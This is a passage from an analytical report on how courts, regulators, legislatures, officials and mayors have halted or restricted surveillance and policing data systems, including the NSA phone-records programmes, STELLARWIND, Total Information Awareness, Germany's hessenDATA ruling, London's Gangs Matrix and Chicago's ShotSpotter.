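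The NSA halted a related programme, which collected internet metadata, more completely that autumn. It stopped both collecting and searching the data after finding compliance problems, and the government abandoned its application for renewal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *FISA Docket PR-TT*.

The NSA also created a director of compliance in 2009, and by 2013 more than 300 people supported its compliance programme, four times as many as in 2009. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence attributed the later, smaller breaches to individual human or supplier error. This is the government's assessment of itself, though it is consistent with a court order that gave the NSA a strong reason to comply.

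### Germany's ruling on police data analysis

Germans could challenge a police data analysis system in court without waiting for the police to admit a breach, because two states had published laws authorizing such systems. In 2017 Hesse bought Gotham, a program from the American company Palantir, and ran it as hessenDATA. It searches across separate police databases for connections between people, groups, places and objects. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), 2,099 people had access to it by December 2022, and the police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. Hamburg had passed a similar law but had never used it.

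On 16 February 2023 the court held that both states had given their police too much freedom to analyse data in order to prevent future crimes. It reasoned that combining old records intrudes on people's privacy further than collecting them did. Software can infer things that no single record contains, and may come close to producing a full profile of a person. The intrusion is more serious when the police can use more data and more powerful methods.

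For serious intrusions of this kind, the court required an "identifiable danger" to something as important as life or liberty. The two laws required no such danger, although they set almost no limits on the data or methods. As worded, they even allowed self-learning systems to predict how dangerous someone was. The court judged the laws by what they permitted, so it did not matter that the states' police lacked such technology.

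This approach made the court less dependent on police reports than Walton had been, since anyone could read the laws. It also meant that the judges never tested the software and had no need to determine how often hessenDATA linked the wrong people. They declined to examine whether the procedural safeguards were adequate for AI because the complainants had not argued that point sufficiently.

The court declared Hamburg's clause void. In Hesse, where police relied on the power, it let the clause continue until the state replaced it, or until 30 September 2023 at the latest. Until then, police could use the power only if specific facts suggested that someone had already committed a particularly serious crime and they expected similar crimes that would endanger life, limb or the security of the state. For each case, an officer had to explain in writing why these conditions held and why the data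 would help. The police could not use information from phone taps, searches of computers, undercover investigators or similarly intrusive sources.

These conditions applied to the precautionary clause, which accounted for about 12,000 of the 14,000 yearly cases. Police could still analyse data under a separate clause for averting dangers, which covered the other 2,000.

The states had argued that officers face ever larger streams of data and cannot search them by hand under time pressure. The Federal Constitutional Court largely accepted this, agreeing in its summary of the ruling, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), that software can produce useful intelligence that milder methods could not produce as effectively. It therefore objected to the breadth of the power but did not require Hesse to give up the program.

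The ruling restricted police use of such software, but politicians also took it as guidance on how to write a valid law that would let police keep it. On the day of the judgment, Bavaria's interior minister announced that he would prepare a legal basis for his state's analysis system, as Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023) reported. Hesse passed a new clause in the summer of 2023, before the deadline. Its original law dated from June 2018, so the police had the defective clause for more than four and a half years before the court intervened.

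### London's Gangs Matrix

A regulator can address faults in daily practice that a challenge to a statute may miss. London's Metropolitan Police set up the Gangs Matrix after the 2011 riots to identify people at risk of committing gang violence or becoming its victims. The Information Commissioner's Office began investigating the database in October 2017, after Amnesty International raised concerns. In November 2018 it issued an enforcement notice that gave the force six months to comply with data-protection law, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO finds Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix seriously breaches data protection laws*.

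The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) found that the Metropolitan Police had failed to distinguish victims from perpetrators in its Gangs Matrix database and had shared too much information with other organisations (IAPP, *ICO finds MPS use of Gangs Matrix violates data protection laws*). Someone who received the record of a young man who had survived a stabbing could therefore mistake him for a suspect. Lander (2018) reported in *Gangs Matrix* that the ICO was concerned about damage and distress to the young Black men over-represented on the list. But the ICO thought the database had a legitimate purpose, and it ordered changes without closing the database.

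The Metropolitan Police removed 374 people from its gangs matrix and maintained that the database had "saved lives", according to BBC News' *Met Police remove 374 names from gangs matrix*. Removing a name from the police list does not by itself remove it from copies other organisations already hold, so the excessive sharing was harder to undo than the bad entries.

Separately, the London mayor's office for policing made nine recommendations and gave the force until the end of 2019 to carry them out, according to its progress report (MOPAC 2021). In 2022 the force settled a legal challenge by claimants represented by the rights group Liberty, and accepted that it had operated the Matrix unlawfully. It closed the database in February 2024 and replaced it with the Violence Harm Assessment.

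Some of the changes made in 2018 and 2019 can be attributed to the notice, but the closure cannot. It came more than five years after the notice, following a review by the mayor and a lawsuit. "Closure" is also a little misleading, because the force still ranks people for violence using a replacement method.

### Two Dutch oversight bodies

Two bodies oversee the Dutch intelligence services. The TIB reviews a minister's permission to use intrusive powers such as hacking or interception before a service uses them. If it finds the permission unlawful, the service can't go ahead. The CTIVD monitors how the services use their powers and has direct access to their systems, files and staff.

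This division deals with a weakness in the NSA case. The American court repeatedly approved the phone-records programme, but it saw the alert list only through the NSA's descriptions. An inspector who could examine the list would have been more likely to notice that most of its numbers lacked approval. She would still have needed to know that the list existed and understand what the software did with it.

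Under the Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017, ministers could reject the findings of the CTIVD's ordinary investigations, but its separate complaints department could issue binding decisions. In 2022, after a complaint by the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, the department ordered the two services to delete five bulk datasets that they had kept too long.

A temporary act that took effect on 1 July 2024 gave the CTIVD a broader binding power. In investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes, it can order the services to end an operation already running and to destroy the data. The minister can appeal to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. The act is due to last at most four years, so the power will lapse in 2028 unless parliament makes it permanent.

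In return, the act let the services undergo some checks during an operation instead of before it. The government had argued that hackers change servers quickly and that a fresh approval for each change was too slow. Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical expert, resigned in 2022 over the proposal because he thought it would remove much of what he was there to assess. His objection was reasonable, since an order given during an operation can cut an intrusion short but can't prevent it. The exchange is fair only if the CTIVD has enough technical staff to notice a problem within days.

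### American offices that can only report

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews US counterterrorism programmes. It can obtain classified records from agencies and recommend changes, but it cannot order any agency to stop a programme. Its best-known report concerned the NSA's collection of phone records. EPIC urged the board to collect agencies' override rates.

President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025, leaving one member when a quorum requires three. Two of the removed members sued, and Judge Reggie Walton ruled in May 2025 that the removals were unlawful. The government appealed, and a federal appeals court suspended his ruling while it considered the case. Without a quorum, the board cannot adopt a report or begin a new investigation as a body.

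The Department of Homeland Security's Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties investigates complaints and advises the department. In March 2025 the department moved to dismiss nearly all of the office's roughly 150 staff, complaining that it and two other offices had obstructed immigration enforcement. After advocacy groups sued, the department said it would continue the functions the law required, but that is a weak assurance when few people remain to perform them.

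The damage to these offices matters even though neither could switch anything off, because a court can suspend a system only after somebody brings it the facts. In 2009, Justice Department lawyers provided those facts after they attended a briefing and asked a question. An office that receives complaints from travellers and detainees can discover problems that such lawyers would never hear about, particularly when a tool makes mistakes without breaking any rule the agency knows of.

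### The agencies' objections

Intelligence and police agencies object to outside stop powers mainly because of speed, expertise and secrecy. The NSA could point to a serious example of the harm missing information can do. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, it intercepted seven calls from the hijacker Khalid al-Mihdhar to an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen. The intercepts did not include his phone number, and analysts wrongly concluded that he was abroad when he was living in San Diego. The Justice Department told the court that American phone records would have supplied the number and might have allowed the NSA to alert the FBI.

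If that is right, a judge who cuts off access to such records at the wrong moment could contribute to a disaster. But the example supports collecting the records, which Walton allowed to continue, more than it supports searching them without approval. A number in contact with a known al-Qaeda house would presumably have met the standard of suspicion, and the exception for threats to life would have covered a real emergency.

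Less urgent searches also remained possible. In June 2009, after a request from the FBI, the NSA sought the court's approval to search for several numbers. The agency later swore that without the phone records a significant number of leads would have gone undiscovered. It offered this as proof of the programme's value, but it is also some evidence that an agency can get useful results while a judge controls access. The public documents do not show how many searches analysts abandoned because applying took too long, which would be the best measure of how much the approval requirement hindered their work.

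Outside bodies acted slowly in the cases described here. Walton issued his main order 46 days after he learned of the alert list, and by then the NSA had turned it off. The German court and the British regulator took much longer. Hasty orders are a less common danger than a faulty system that runs for years before anyone with authority decides what to do.

The objection about expertise is partly correct. Judges seldom know how a database works, and Walton acknowledged that he had to "rely heavily on the government" to monitor the programme. But the NSA admitted that none of its own people fully understood the system either. A judge can deal with this by requiring the agency to explain its software and prove that it works before using it again. The judge will still struggle to assess the proof, and the breaches of September 2009 suggest that a court would benefit from its own technical staff.

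A court can oversee a secret programme if its judges can read classified documents. The whole alert-list dispute took place in secret, and congressional committees received the papers without making them public. Because of this secrecy, nobody outside the government could challenge its account of the violations or of the programme's value. Americans learned of the case in 2013, four years after the searches resumed.

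## Intelligence programmes stopped from inside government

American officials have sometimes stopped intelligence programmes without waiting for a court to find a breach. In 2003 Congress stopped funding a research programme. In 2004 senior lawyers refused to approve a secret programme that was already running, and around the start of 2019 the NSA ended one of its own. All three cases involved large-scale data analysis, and most of the technology predates today's AI. They still help show who can stop which programmes, because much of the record eventually became public, which is rare for intelligence systems.

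### Total Information Awareness

By late 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, was running Total Information Awareness (TIA), a project to develop software that would search large collections of data for signs of terrorist plots. DARPA expected to have a prototype within three to five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*. Edward Aldridge, a Pentagon under secretary, suggested that if the software worked, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would get it to use against domestic terrorism.

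InternetNews' *Congress Kills TIA Program* reported that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, saw Total Information Awareness (TIA) as a plan to mine records of credit-card purchases, car rentals and airline tickets for suspicious patterns. In May 2003 the Department of Defense (2003) told Congress that the programme was meant to find foreign terrorists and that DARPA had renamed it Terrorism Information Awareness to make this clear, but the new name did not satisfy the critics.

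Aldridge put the cost of the TIA system at $10 million in 2003, while IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead—Long Live TIA* counted 26 research projects with budgets of about $140 million for roughly the same year. Both figures could be right. Aldridge may have counted only the system that would join the tools together, while the larger figure covers the research behind it. If Congress had cut only Aldridge's $10 million, most of the work could have continued.

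The House of Representatives wanted to end TIA but keep some research on data mining, privacy and security. The Senate wanted no money for any of the projects, and negotiators from the two chambers adopted the Senate's version. They put the ban in a $368 billion defence bill, which the Senate passed by 95 votes to 0, according to Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003). The vote is poor evidence of how many senators opposed TIA, because it covered the whole defence budget. The size of the bill gave Congress leverage, since President George W. Bush could hardly veto the Pentagon's money to save one research project.

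Congress anticipated another change of name, so the ban in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003) covered "any successor program" in any federal department, as well as the individual components that DARPA had developed. The negotiators also told DARPA to immediately close the Information Awareness Office, which ran TIA.

### What Congress allowed to continue

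Four of the office's projects, which Congress declared were not parts of TIA, could stay at DARPA. One looked for early signs of a biological attack, two concerned wargaming, and one processed speech and text in several languages. DARPA had to give up the data-scanning work and its research on recognising people at a distance by their faces or the way they walked, according to an Associated Press report that KDnuggets (2003) reprinted.

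The larger exception was for "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" used in foreign intelligence against terrorism. That phrase is broad enough to describe TIA itself. Congress described this work in a classified annex and paid for it through the National Foreign Intelligence Program, a secret budget that the CIA, the FBI, the NSA and other agencies managed jointly. Outsiders could not read the annex to check whether any of the tools in it had come from DARPA.

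The intelligence agencies also had similar research of their own, including a programme called Novel Intelligence from Massive Data (Secrecy News, 2003). Closing DARPA's office therefore left other officials working on much the same problem, though this is not evidence that anyone moved TIA into that programme under a new name.

Congress allowed agencies to use the exempted tools only in lawful military operations abroad or in lawful foreign-intelligence work conducted "wholly overseas, or wholly against non-United States citizens". Senator Ron Wyden, a leading opponent of TIA, took this to mean that the government would not spy on law-abiding Americans at home. Because work aimed wholly at non-citizens did not also have to be overseas, an agency could apparently use the tools on a foreign student in Ohio, although IEEE Spectrum described the limit as a ban on domestic use.

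The strict term "wholly" would be hard to enforce for this kind of software. Travel or phone records usually mix citizens with foreigners, and a program that looks for unknown suspects has to search them before anyone knows who the suspects are. Someone would have to remove citizens' records first. The limits also applied only to deployment, so researchers could keep building and testing the tools.

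Congress stopped DARPA's programme quickly and thoroughly, but the law it passed included an exception that deliberately let the intelligence agencies pursue the same goal in secret. Because the law allowed this work, it was not evasion by the agencies.

### STELLARWIND's missing signature

On 4 October 2001 President Bush secretly authorised the NSA to conduct surveillance inside the United States without court orders. Under this programme, code-named STELLARWIND, the NSA intercepted international phone calls and emails. It also collected phone and internet metadata in bulk, which recorded who had contacted whom but not what they said. Analysts used the metadata to trace the contacts of suspected terrorists and sent leads to the FBI and the CIA. The main account of what followed is a 2009 joint report by the Inspectors General of five departments and agencies. The government declassified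 parts of the report in 2015.

Each authorisation lasted only 30 to 60 days, and the attorney general, who heads the Justice Department, certified every renewal "as to form and legality". *Working Thread on Warrantless Wiretapping IG Report* (emptywheel, 2009) quotes a passage from the inspectors general saying that no law required this. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, thought the signature important because it assured the NSA that the attorney general considered the programme legal. The signature was a check only by custom, so the president could act without it, but other officials might then refuse to take part.

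For two years, the Attorney General's signature was a weak check on the programme. John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel who advised on it, and the White House decided who else could know about it. Attorney General John Ashcroft asked the White House to clear his deputy, Larry Thompson, but it never did. Until March 2004, Ashcroft did not know exactly what some of the activities he approved involved, according to Lincoln Daily News (2009). The Justice Department's inspector general later called the reliance on a single lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate".

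The problems came to light because Yoo left in May 2003 and other lawyers read his work. Patrick Philbin noticed that Yoo had ignored a wartime provision of the surveillance law. Jack Goldsmith, who took over the Office of Legal Counsel that October, agreed that the analysis was flawed. *George W. Bush Made Retroactive N.S.A. ‘Fix’ After Hospital Room Showdown* (Savage, 2015) describes another problem they found. Bush's orders let the NSA acquire metadata only if one end of the communication was foreign or the message was linked to terrorism, but the agency was apparently collecting purely domestic records in bulk.

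Even so, Philbin and Goldsmith advised Ashcroft to keep certifying the programme through January 2004. They had not yet concluded that it was illegal, and White House officials had promised them to "pull the plug" if the legal problems proved serious enough. The lawyers' caution is understandable, but the programme continued for months under a legal analysis that the Justice Department's experts no longer trusted.

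### The confrontation of March 2004

The current authorisation was due to expire on 11 March. A week earlier Ashcroft fell seriously ill, and his new deputy, James Comey, took over his powers. Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin had already decided that Yoo's opinions did not cover everything the NSA was doing. On 9 March Gonzales asked for a 30-day extension, which would have given Ashcroft time to recover. Goldsmith refused to recommend it because parts of the programme lacked legal support.

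Vice President Dick Cheney suggested the same day that the president might have to renew the programme without the Justice Department. FBI director Robert Mueller answered that he "could have a problem with that". On 10 March the White House briefed eight congressional leaders on the programme and invited nobody from the department. Gonzales said afterwards that the leaders' consensus was to continue it.

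That evening Gonzales and Andrew Card, the president's chief of staff, went to see Ashcroft in intensive care. Gonzales brought the new authorisation for him to sign. Ashcroft told them his objections and said that Comey was now the attorney general.

Bush signed the renewal the next morning, with Gonzales certifying it in place of the Justice Department, so the department's refusal did not stop the programme for even a day. The new text was meant to close the gap that the lawyers had found. It said that the NSA "acquired" a record only when an analyst searched for and retrieved it, and that earlier authorisations had always meant this. This reading allowed the agency to store everyone's records without having acquired them. The NSA later tried a similar argument about "archived" records in the alert-list case.

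The threat to resign was more effective. On 12 March Mueller wrote in a draft letter, "I am forced to withdraw the FBI from participation in the program", and said he would resign if the president ordered the bureau to continue without further legal advice. Comey, Goldsmith and other senior officials also considered leaving. Mueller never sent the letter, but he told Bush his concerns in person that day. Bush had just told Comey that he needed only until 6 May and would shut the programme down if Congress had not changed the law by then. After hearing Mueller's concerns, Bush told him to work with Comey on the legal problems.

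Mueller had unusual leverage because the FBI investigated many of the programme's leads. Without the bureau, the NSA could have kept producing leads about people in the United States but would have lost the main agency able to pursue them. His resignation would also have prompted questions about a programme that was still secret.

Comey decided not to order the FBI to stop cooperating, because Goldsmith advised him that the president's view of the law bound the whole executive branch, including the acting attorney general. Comey could argue, refuse to sign and resign, but by Goldsmith's advice he could not overrule the president.

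On 16 March Comey advised the White House in writing that part of the collection still lacked legal support. Gonzales replied that the president had already settled the question for the executive branch, but three days later Bush narrowed the programme. Savage writes that Bush did so to avert mass resignations. The order of events supports that explanation, because the legal objections alone had failed on 11 March. But the inspectors general could not fully test it, because Card, Ashcroft and Cheney's counsel, David Addington, did not give them interviews.

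### Which part stopped, and how it returned

What Bush changed is redacted in the declassified report by the inspectors general. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, used a leaked report by the NSA's inspector general to identify it as the bulk collection of internet metadata. The Week's *How the NSA won its war* reached the same conclusion from the same leak, so it is not independent confirmation. According to Savage, the Justice Department also persuaded the White House to limit the programme to al-Qaeda investigations.

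The collection of phone metadata and the interception of calls and emails continued under the president's authority. Bush had said he might shut everything down on 6 May. That day, Goldsmith and Philbin completed a new legal opinion, in which they argued that Congress had permitted such surveillance of al-Qaeda and its affiliates when it authorised military force after the attacks of 2001.

| Activity | After March 2004 | Later authority |
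|---|---|---|
| Bulk internet metadata | Stopped | Surveillance court order of 14 July 2004 |
| Bulk phone metadata | Continued | Surveillance court order of 24 May 2006 |
| Contents of international calls and emails | Continued | Surveillance court orders by January 2007 |

The internet collection was off for 110 to 117 days, depending on whether the count starts from Bush's modification of 19 March or from 26 March, the date EFF gives for the change. The NSA resumed it under an order from Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. She relied on a law about devices that record the numbers or addresses someone contacts, but not the contents of the communications.

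The government's application proposed limiting access to the database to ten analysts and requiring one of seven senior officials to approve each search. The NSA expected to send the FBI and the CIA about 400 tips a year. Kollar-Kotelly also required the agency to log its searches and keep the data separate from other information. Each search had to meet the standard of suspicion that the court later applied to phone records, and that suspicion could not rest solely on activity protected by the constitutional right to free speech.

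These controls were an improvement on a secret presidential order, but they did not require the NSA to collect less. Several officials told the inspectors general they considered the court order a great success because it gave the government all the authority it wanted for bulk collection. The Justice lawyers had objected to the programme's legal basis, and once a judge supplied a new one, they had little reason to keep blocking the collection.

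The NSA broke the new rules from the day Kollar-Kotelly signed the order, making unauthorised collections. The court later found that the agency had "violated its own proposed limitations". Kollar-Kotelly was reluctant to renew the order after learning of the violations, but she did so on similar terms. The agency had also been allowed to keep collecting in the alert-list case after a judge discovered violations.

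The government brought phone metadata collection under the court's authority for a different reason. In December 2005 the New York Times revealed that the NSA was intercepting Americans' international communications without warrants, and Bush confirmed it the next day. According to the inspectors general, outside events like this mainly determined when the government applied to the court. When the court approved the collection in May 2006, officials had been collecting the records without a court order for more than four years. The approval created the programme whose alert list Judge Walton later examined.

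Even before July 2004, Kollar-Kotelly could not order the NSA to stop a programme that the president ran outside her court, but she could keep its leads out of the warrant applications she approved. When officials told her about the changes in March, she had them check whether any phone number or email address in an application also appeared in the programme's reports. She allowed those that did only if the FBI had an independent reason to investigate them or would inevitably have found them anyway. The checks were slow work for the Justice Department's lawyers, but the inspectors general found no case in which this requirement prevented the government from getting a warrant.

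It is hard to say what the country lost while the internet collection was off. Most leads from the whole programme had no connection to terrorism, Lincoln Daily News reported, though that alone does not make a search for rare targets useless. The CIA never assessed the programme systematically, and FBI agents had trouble separating its contribution from that of other sources, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush-era surveillance went beyond wiretaps*. Cheney told Comey that the programme was critically important, but neither Cheney nor his opponents had good figures to settle the point.

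### The phone-records programme that the NSA switched off

Congress banned the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, exposed it. To win the intelligence agencies' support, the law's sponsors let the NSA keep a narrower way of tracing contacts, according to *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance* by the Project On Government Oversight, which campaigns against government abuses. The law allowed the NSA to obtain records from phone companies about a target's contacts, and then about those people's contacts.

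Under the narrower programme, the NSA still obtained more than 434 million call records in 2018 by targeting only 11 people, according to FCW, a magazine about government technology. That is about 39 million records per target, although some were duplicates.

Tracing contacts in two steps also multiplies mistakes. Suppose a phone company wrongly reports that a target phoned Ms Reed, who has 200 contacts. The NSA would then receive records of her calls with 200 people who have no connection to the target. Greg Nojeim of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FCW that errors of this kind had led the NSA to collect large numbers of records illegally.

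The NSA deleted the records and suspended the programme, which Congress had created by statute, without any public order. The public first heard of the suspension in 2019, when Luke Murry, a congressional adviser, mentioned in passing in an interview that the NSA had shelved the programme several months before. The date is slightly uncertain, because *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* (Setzer, 2020) puts the suspension in early 2019.

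Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, confirmed the suspension in August 2019. In a letter that The Washington Times (2019) quotes, he said officials had weighed the programme's "relative intelligence value, associated costs, and compliance and data integrity concerns". In the same letter he asked Congress to make the legal authority permanent, because technology and the habits of America's adversaries would keep changing.

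Coats explained the suspension in a letter that asked Congress to remove the expiry date on the NSA's authority to run the programme. Keeping the authority for a suspended programme had some logic, because a tool that produces little today might be useful later, and Congress could take months to restore a lapsed power. But permanent authority would have let the NSA restart the programme without persuading Congress that it had solved the problems. An expiry date obliges the government to explain a programme every few years.

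The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported in February 2020 that the programme had cost over $100 million and produced 15 intelligence reports between 2015 and 2019. Only two gave the FBI information it did not already have. After one, the bureau vetted a person and decided that no further action was needed. The other contained new information about a phone number the authorities already knew, and led to a foreign-intelligence investigation.

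The government therefore spent about $7 million per report, or $50 million per report with new information. A single investigation could justify the whole sum if it prevented an attack, but nothing in the board's published findings suggests that this one did. The figures also support the NSA's judgment that the programme was not worth running. The board published them about a year after the suspension, so they cannot have caused it. They were more useful to Congress, which had extended the authority from December 2019 to 15 March 2020 while it considered a longer renewal.

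Coats gave value, cost and compliance as joint reasons, so it is hard to know which mattered most. In 2009 the agency had also broken the rules on phone records, on a larger scale, but it worked for months to regain access because it considered those records important. Compliance problems seem more likely to persuade an agency to give up a programme when it is producing little.

### What each stop depended on

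| | Total Information Awareness | STELLARWIND | Phone records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who started the stop | Congress | Justice Department lawyers, with the FBI's director | The NSA |
| Their leverage | Control of the money | Threats to resign and withdraw the FBI | Direct control of the programme |
| What stopped | DARPA's programme and office | Bulk internet metadata, for under four months | The whole programme |
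| What officials deleted | The funding ban required no deletion | Some intercepts from 2001 to 2007, despite a promise to keep them | The records collected under the 2015 law |
| What survived | Four DARPA projects and classified research | The other collection, and later the internet collection under court orders | The legal authority, until at least March 2020 |

Congress had the strongest formal power to stop a programme, but it used that power against the one it could debate in public. In September 2003 it ended TIA, which was still a research project. Less than six months later, the White House told eight congressional leaders that the Justice Department objected to a surveillance programme already in operation. According to Gonzales, the leaders wanted the programme to continue. Other members of Congress did not know about the dispute, so they could not have tried to cut the programme's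 funding.

A right to refuse a signature also does little to stop a programme if the people seeking the signature can choose which lawyers know about it. The White House controlled who knew about STELLARWIND, so Goldsmith needed its permission to involve Comey, his superior, and Gonzales and Addington resisted for weeks. If they had kept refusing, Ashcroft's illness might have left nobody in charge of the Justice Department who understood the objections.

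The NSA's decision of 2018 or 2019 came closest to a shutdown. Officials called it a suspension, but the agency ended the collection and destroyed the records, so it would have had to gather new ones to restart. TIA's closure was more final for DARPA, but researchers elsewhere could continue similar work. In 2004, the NSA only had to wait for a new legal authority to resume.

Deleting data can also protect the agency instead of the people in its files. *National Security Agency deleted data it promised to keep for court proceedings* (TheBlaze, 2018) relays a Politico report that the NSA destroyed internet communications it had intercepted between 2001 and 2007, although it had promised to preserve them for lawsuits over Bush's warrantless wiretapping. The people who sued may have needed that material to prove the agency had intercepted their messages. An official who orders a shutdown should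 therefore cut off analysts' access at once, but let a court decide what to keep as evidence before anyone erases the rest.

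## Police systems stopped by mayors, councils and chiefs

Unlike secret intelligence programmes, most police systems run on city contracts, and police boards can question chiefs about them in public. Chiefs, mayors, councils and boards share the power to stop these systems, and they often disagree. In Chicago, the mayor switched off a gunshot detector against the council's wishes. In Los Angeles, New Orleans and Milwaukee, police chiefs stopped systems themselves, usually after someone else had questioned their use.

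### Who holds which power

A police chief can stop a system faster than a mayor or council can, by sending officers a written directive, but the chief or a successor can withdraw that directive just as quickly. A mayor usually chooses the chief and heads the administration that signs and renews contracts.

A council can restrict the police by ordinance, refuse funding or delay a purchase. In October 2026 the Los Angeles City Council delayed an agreement for hundreds of number-plate readers, according to *LAPD's ALPR Pilot Program Put On Hold by City Council* (2026). It is much harder for a council to keep a system running, because a mayor can decline to sign a contract even when the council has budgeted for it.

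The powers of police boards vary. *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (Jannene, 2026) explains that a 2023 Wisconsin law took away the Milwaukee Fire and Police Commission's power to make policy, but the commission can still issue directives to the chief. An elected sheriff is more independent. Milwaukee County's supervisors, worried about their sheriff's interest in face recognition, passed a resolution that only requested a countywide policy.

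### How ShotSpotter raised an alert

SoundThinking's ShotSpotter system listens for gunfire through microphones on streetlights and utility poles. Chicago tried gunshot detectors in 2003 and judged them ineffective and too expensive. In 2018 it signed a three-year, $33 million contract for ShotSpotter that covered 12 police districts and made the city SoundThinking's largest customer.

Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) describes how an alert reached the police.

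1. Software flags a bang that resembles a gunshot and estimates its location from the time and angle at which the sound reaches several sensors.
2. An employee at the company's review centre listens to the recording and decides whether it is gunfire. Fireworks are a common source of mistakes.
3. A confirmed alert appears on an app that police analysts, emergency dispatchers and some patrol officers can see.
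4. An analyst reports it to the dispatchers, who send officers to search for victims, suspects and evidence.

The person whose job was to reject false alerts worked for the supplier. Police rules called for immediate dispatch once the supplier confirmed an alert, so officers mostly began using their own judgment when they reached the scene.

### What the inspector general found in 2021

The inspector general examined 50,176 confirmed alerts from January 2020 to May 2021, or nearly 100 a day. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them (9.1%). They recorded no outcome for more than 8,000 alerts, and excluding those raises the share to 10.9%. Officers documented stops of people linked to only 2.1% of alerts.

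These figures do not measure the system's accuracy, because a correct alert may lead to no evidence if someone fires into the air and drives away. *Police Behavior Patterns Through Radio Analysis* (2026) describes ShotSpotter's false-positive rate as extremely high, but the Chicago figures alone can't prove that. *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, a reply from the supplier, SoundThinking, rightly points out that the inspector general's office audited police use of the tool, not the tool itself, using incomplete data. That doesn't settle whether the city gained enough from sending officers to some 45,000 places where they recorded no evidence of a gun crime.

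The inspector general also found that ShotSpotter had changed how some officers saw the people around them. In reports on street stops, some officers cited how often alerts occurred in the area rather than a specific alert. Reviewing individual alerts more carefully would do little to change this, because those officers were relying on a neighbourhood's reputation.

The office made no recommendations. It reported too late to influence the contract, because in December 2020 the city had already extended it to August 2023 at the police department's request.

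### The mayor switches it off

Brandon Johnson campaigned on ending ShotSpotter, and as mayor he let the contract run out in 2024. He said there was no evidence that it worked, that it cost too much and that it led to overpolicing in Black and brown neighbourhoods, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*. In March 2021 an officer responding to an alert shot and killed 13-year-old Adam Toledo, and Johnson also blamed the system for his death, according to WTTW News' *CPD Data Shows Steep Drop in Shootings, Homicides* (2025). Toledo's death is better evidence about how officers behave after an alert than about whether alerts are accurate.

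Mayor Brandon Johnson put the cost at $100 million. CBS News' *Alders frustrated with delay in Mayor Brandon Johnson's promise to replace ShotSpotter* gives roughly $50 million, so his figure may be about twice the actual cost.

Police defend ShotSpotter on the grounds that many people do not report gunfire. Eddie Johnson, a former police superintendent, argued that without alerts officers might not know about a shooting until someone called. The inspector general's report cites research in which residents of Washington, DC, called 911 about only 12.4% of shooting incidents. Callers may also get the location wrong. Michael Pfleger, a South Side priest, said in FOX 32 Chicago's *Nearly a year later, Chicago still hasn't chosen a ShotSpotter successor* that echoes had misled him about where shots came from, and that an operator had declined to send anyone without a location.

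Chicago's city council passed an ordinance to keep ShotSpotter ward by ward. The mayor called the ordinance unenforceable and shut the system down anyway in September 2024, according to CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*. The supplier needed a city contract to continue, and the officials who sign contracts worked for the mayor. The council could have ended ShotSpotter against the mayor's wishes by refusing to fund it.

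Outsiders could later confirm the shutdown from police radio. *Police Behavior Patterns Through Radio Analysis* searched radio transcripts for the system's name and found a clear difference between cities with an active contract and those without one, including Chicago.

### Deaths and response times

Shortly before the switch-off, *Researchers* (2024), a Chicago Tribune opinion article from the University of Chicago Crime Lab, presented new evidence that ShotSpotter saved lives. The researchers compared shootings across the boundaries between police districts with and without sensors. Streets that close together tend to be alike, so a difference in survival is more likely to come from the sensors. The Star Tribune reported that after ShotSpotter went live, the share of victims who died was about 4 percentage points lower in the areas that had it, and that the overall death rate was 17%.

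The study had a sensible design but an uncertain result. The researchers estimated a three-in-four chance that ShotSpotter saved about 85 lives a year, according to an editorial on ArcaMax. That leaves a one-in-four chance that it did not, which is much more doubt than researchers usually accept before they call an effect established. By November 2026 Bill Conway, an alderman who wanted the system back, was citing the 85 lives without mentioning the odds.

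Officers who answer a gunshot alert are not available for other calls. Topper, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, studied what happened to Chicago's most urgent 911 calls when the city introduced ShotSpotter. Dispatchers took about a minute longer to send officers, and the total time from call to arrival rose by nearly two minutes. Officers also became about 9% less likely to make an arrest on those calls, and 14% less likely in cases of domestic battery. The delays were concentrated in periods with few officers on duty or many alerts, which is consistent with alerts taking up officers' time.

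The same effect seems to have reversed after the shutdown. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* first compared the six months before with the six months after. In police beats that had lost their sensors, officers reached urgent calls 4.2 minutes faster, about twice the improvement elsewhere. But the earlier period included the summer and the later one included the winter, so it also compared the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025.

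| Beats | Improvement in response time, January–September |
|---|---|
| Formerly with ShotSpotter | 2.36 minutes |
| Never with ShotSpotter | 1.10 minutes |
| Difference | 1.26 minutes |

The 1.26-minute difference is a better estimate than the widely quoted 4.2 minutes because it accounts for the season and for whatever made police faster citywide. It is also fairly close to Topper's figure for the introduction of the sensors. However, the sensors were on the South and West Sides, and the difference may partly reflect something else that changed there in 2025.

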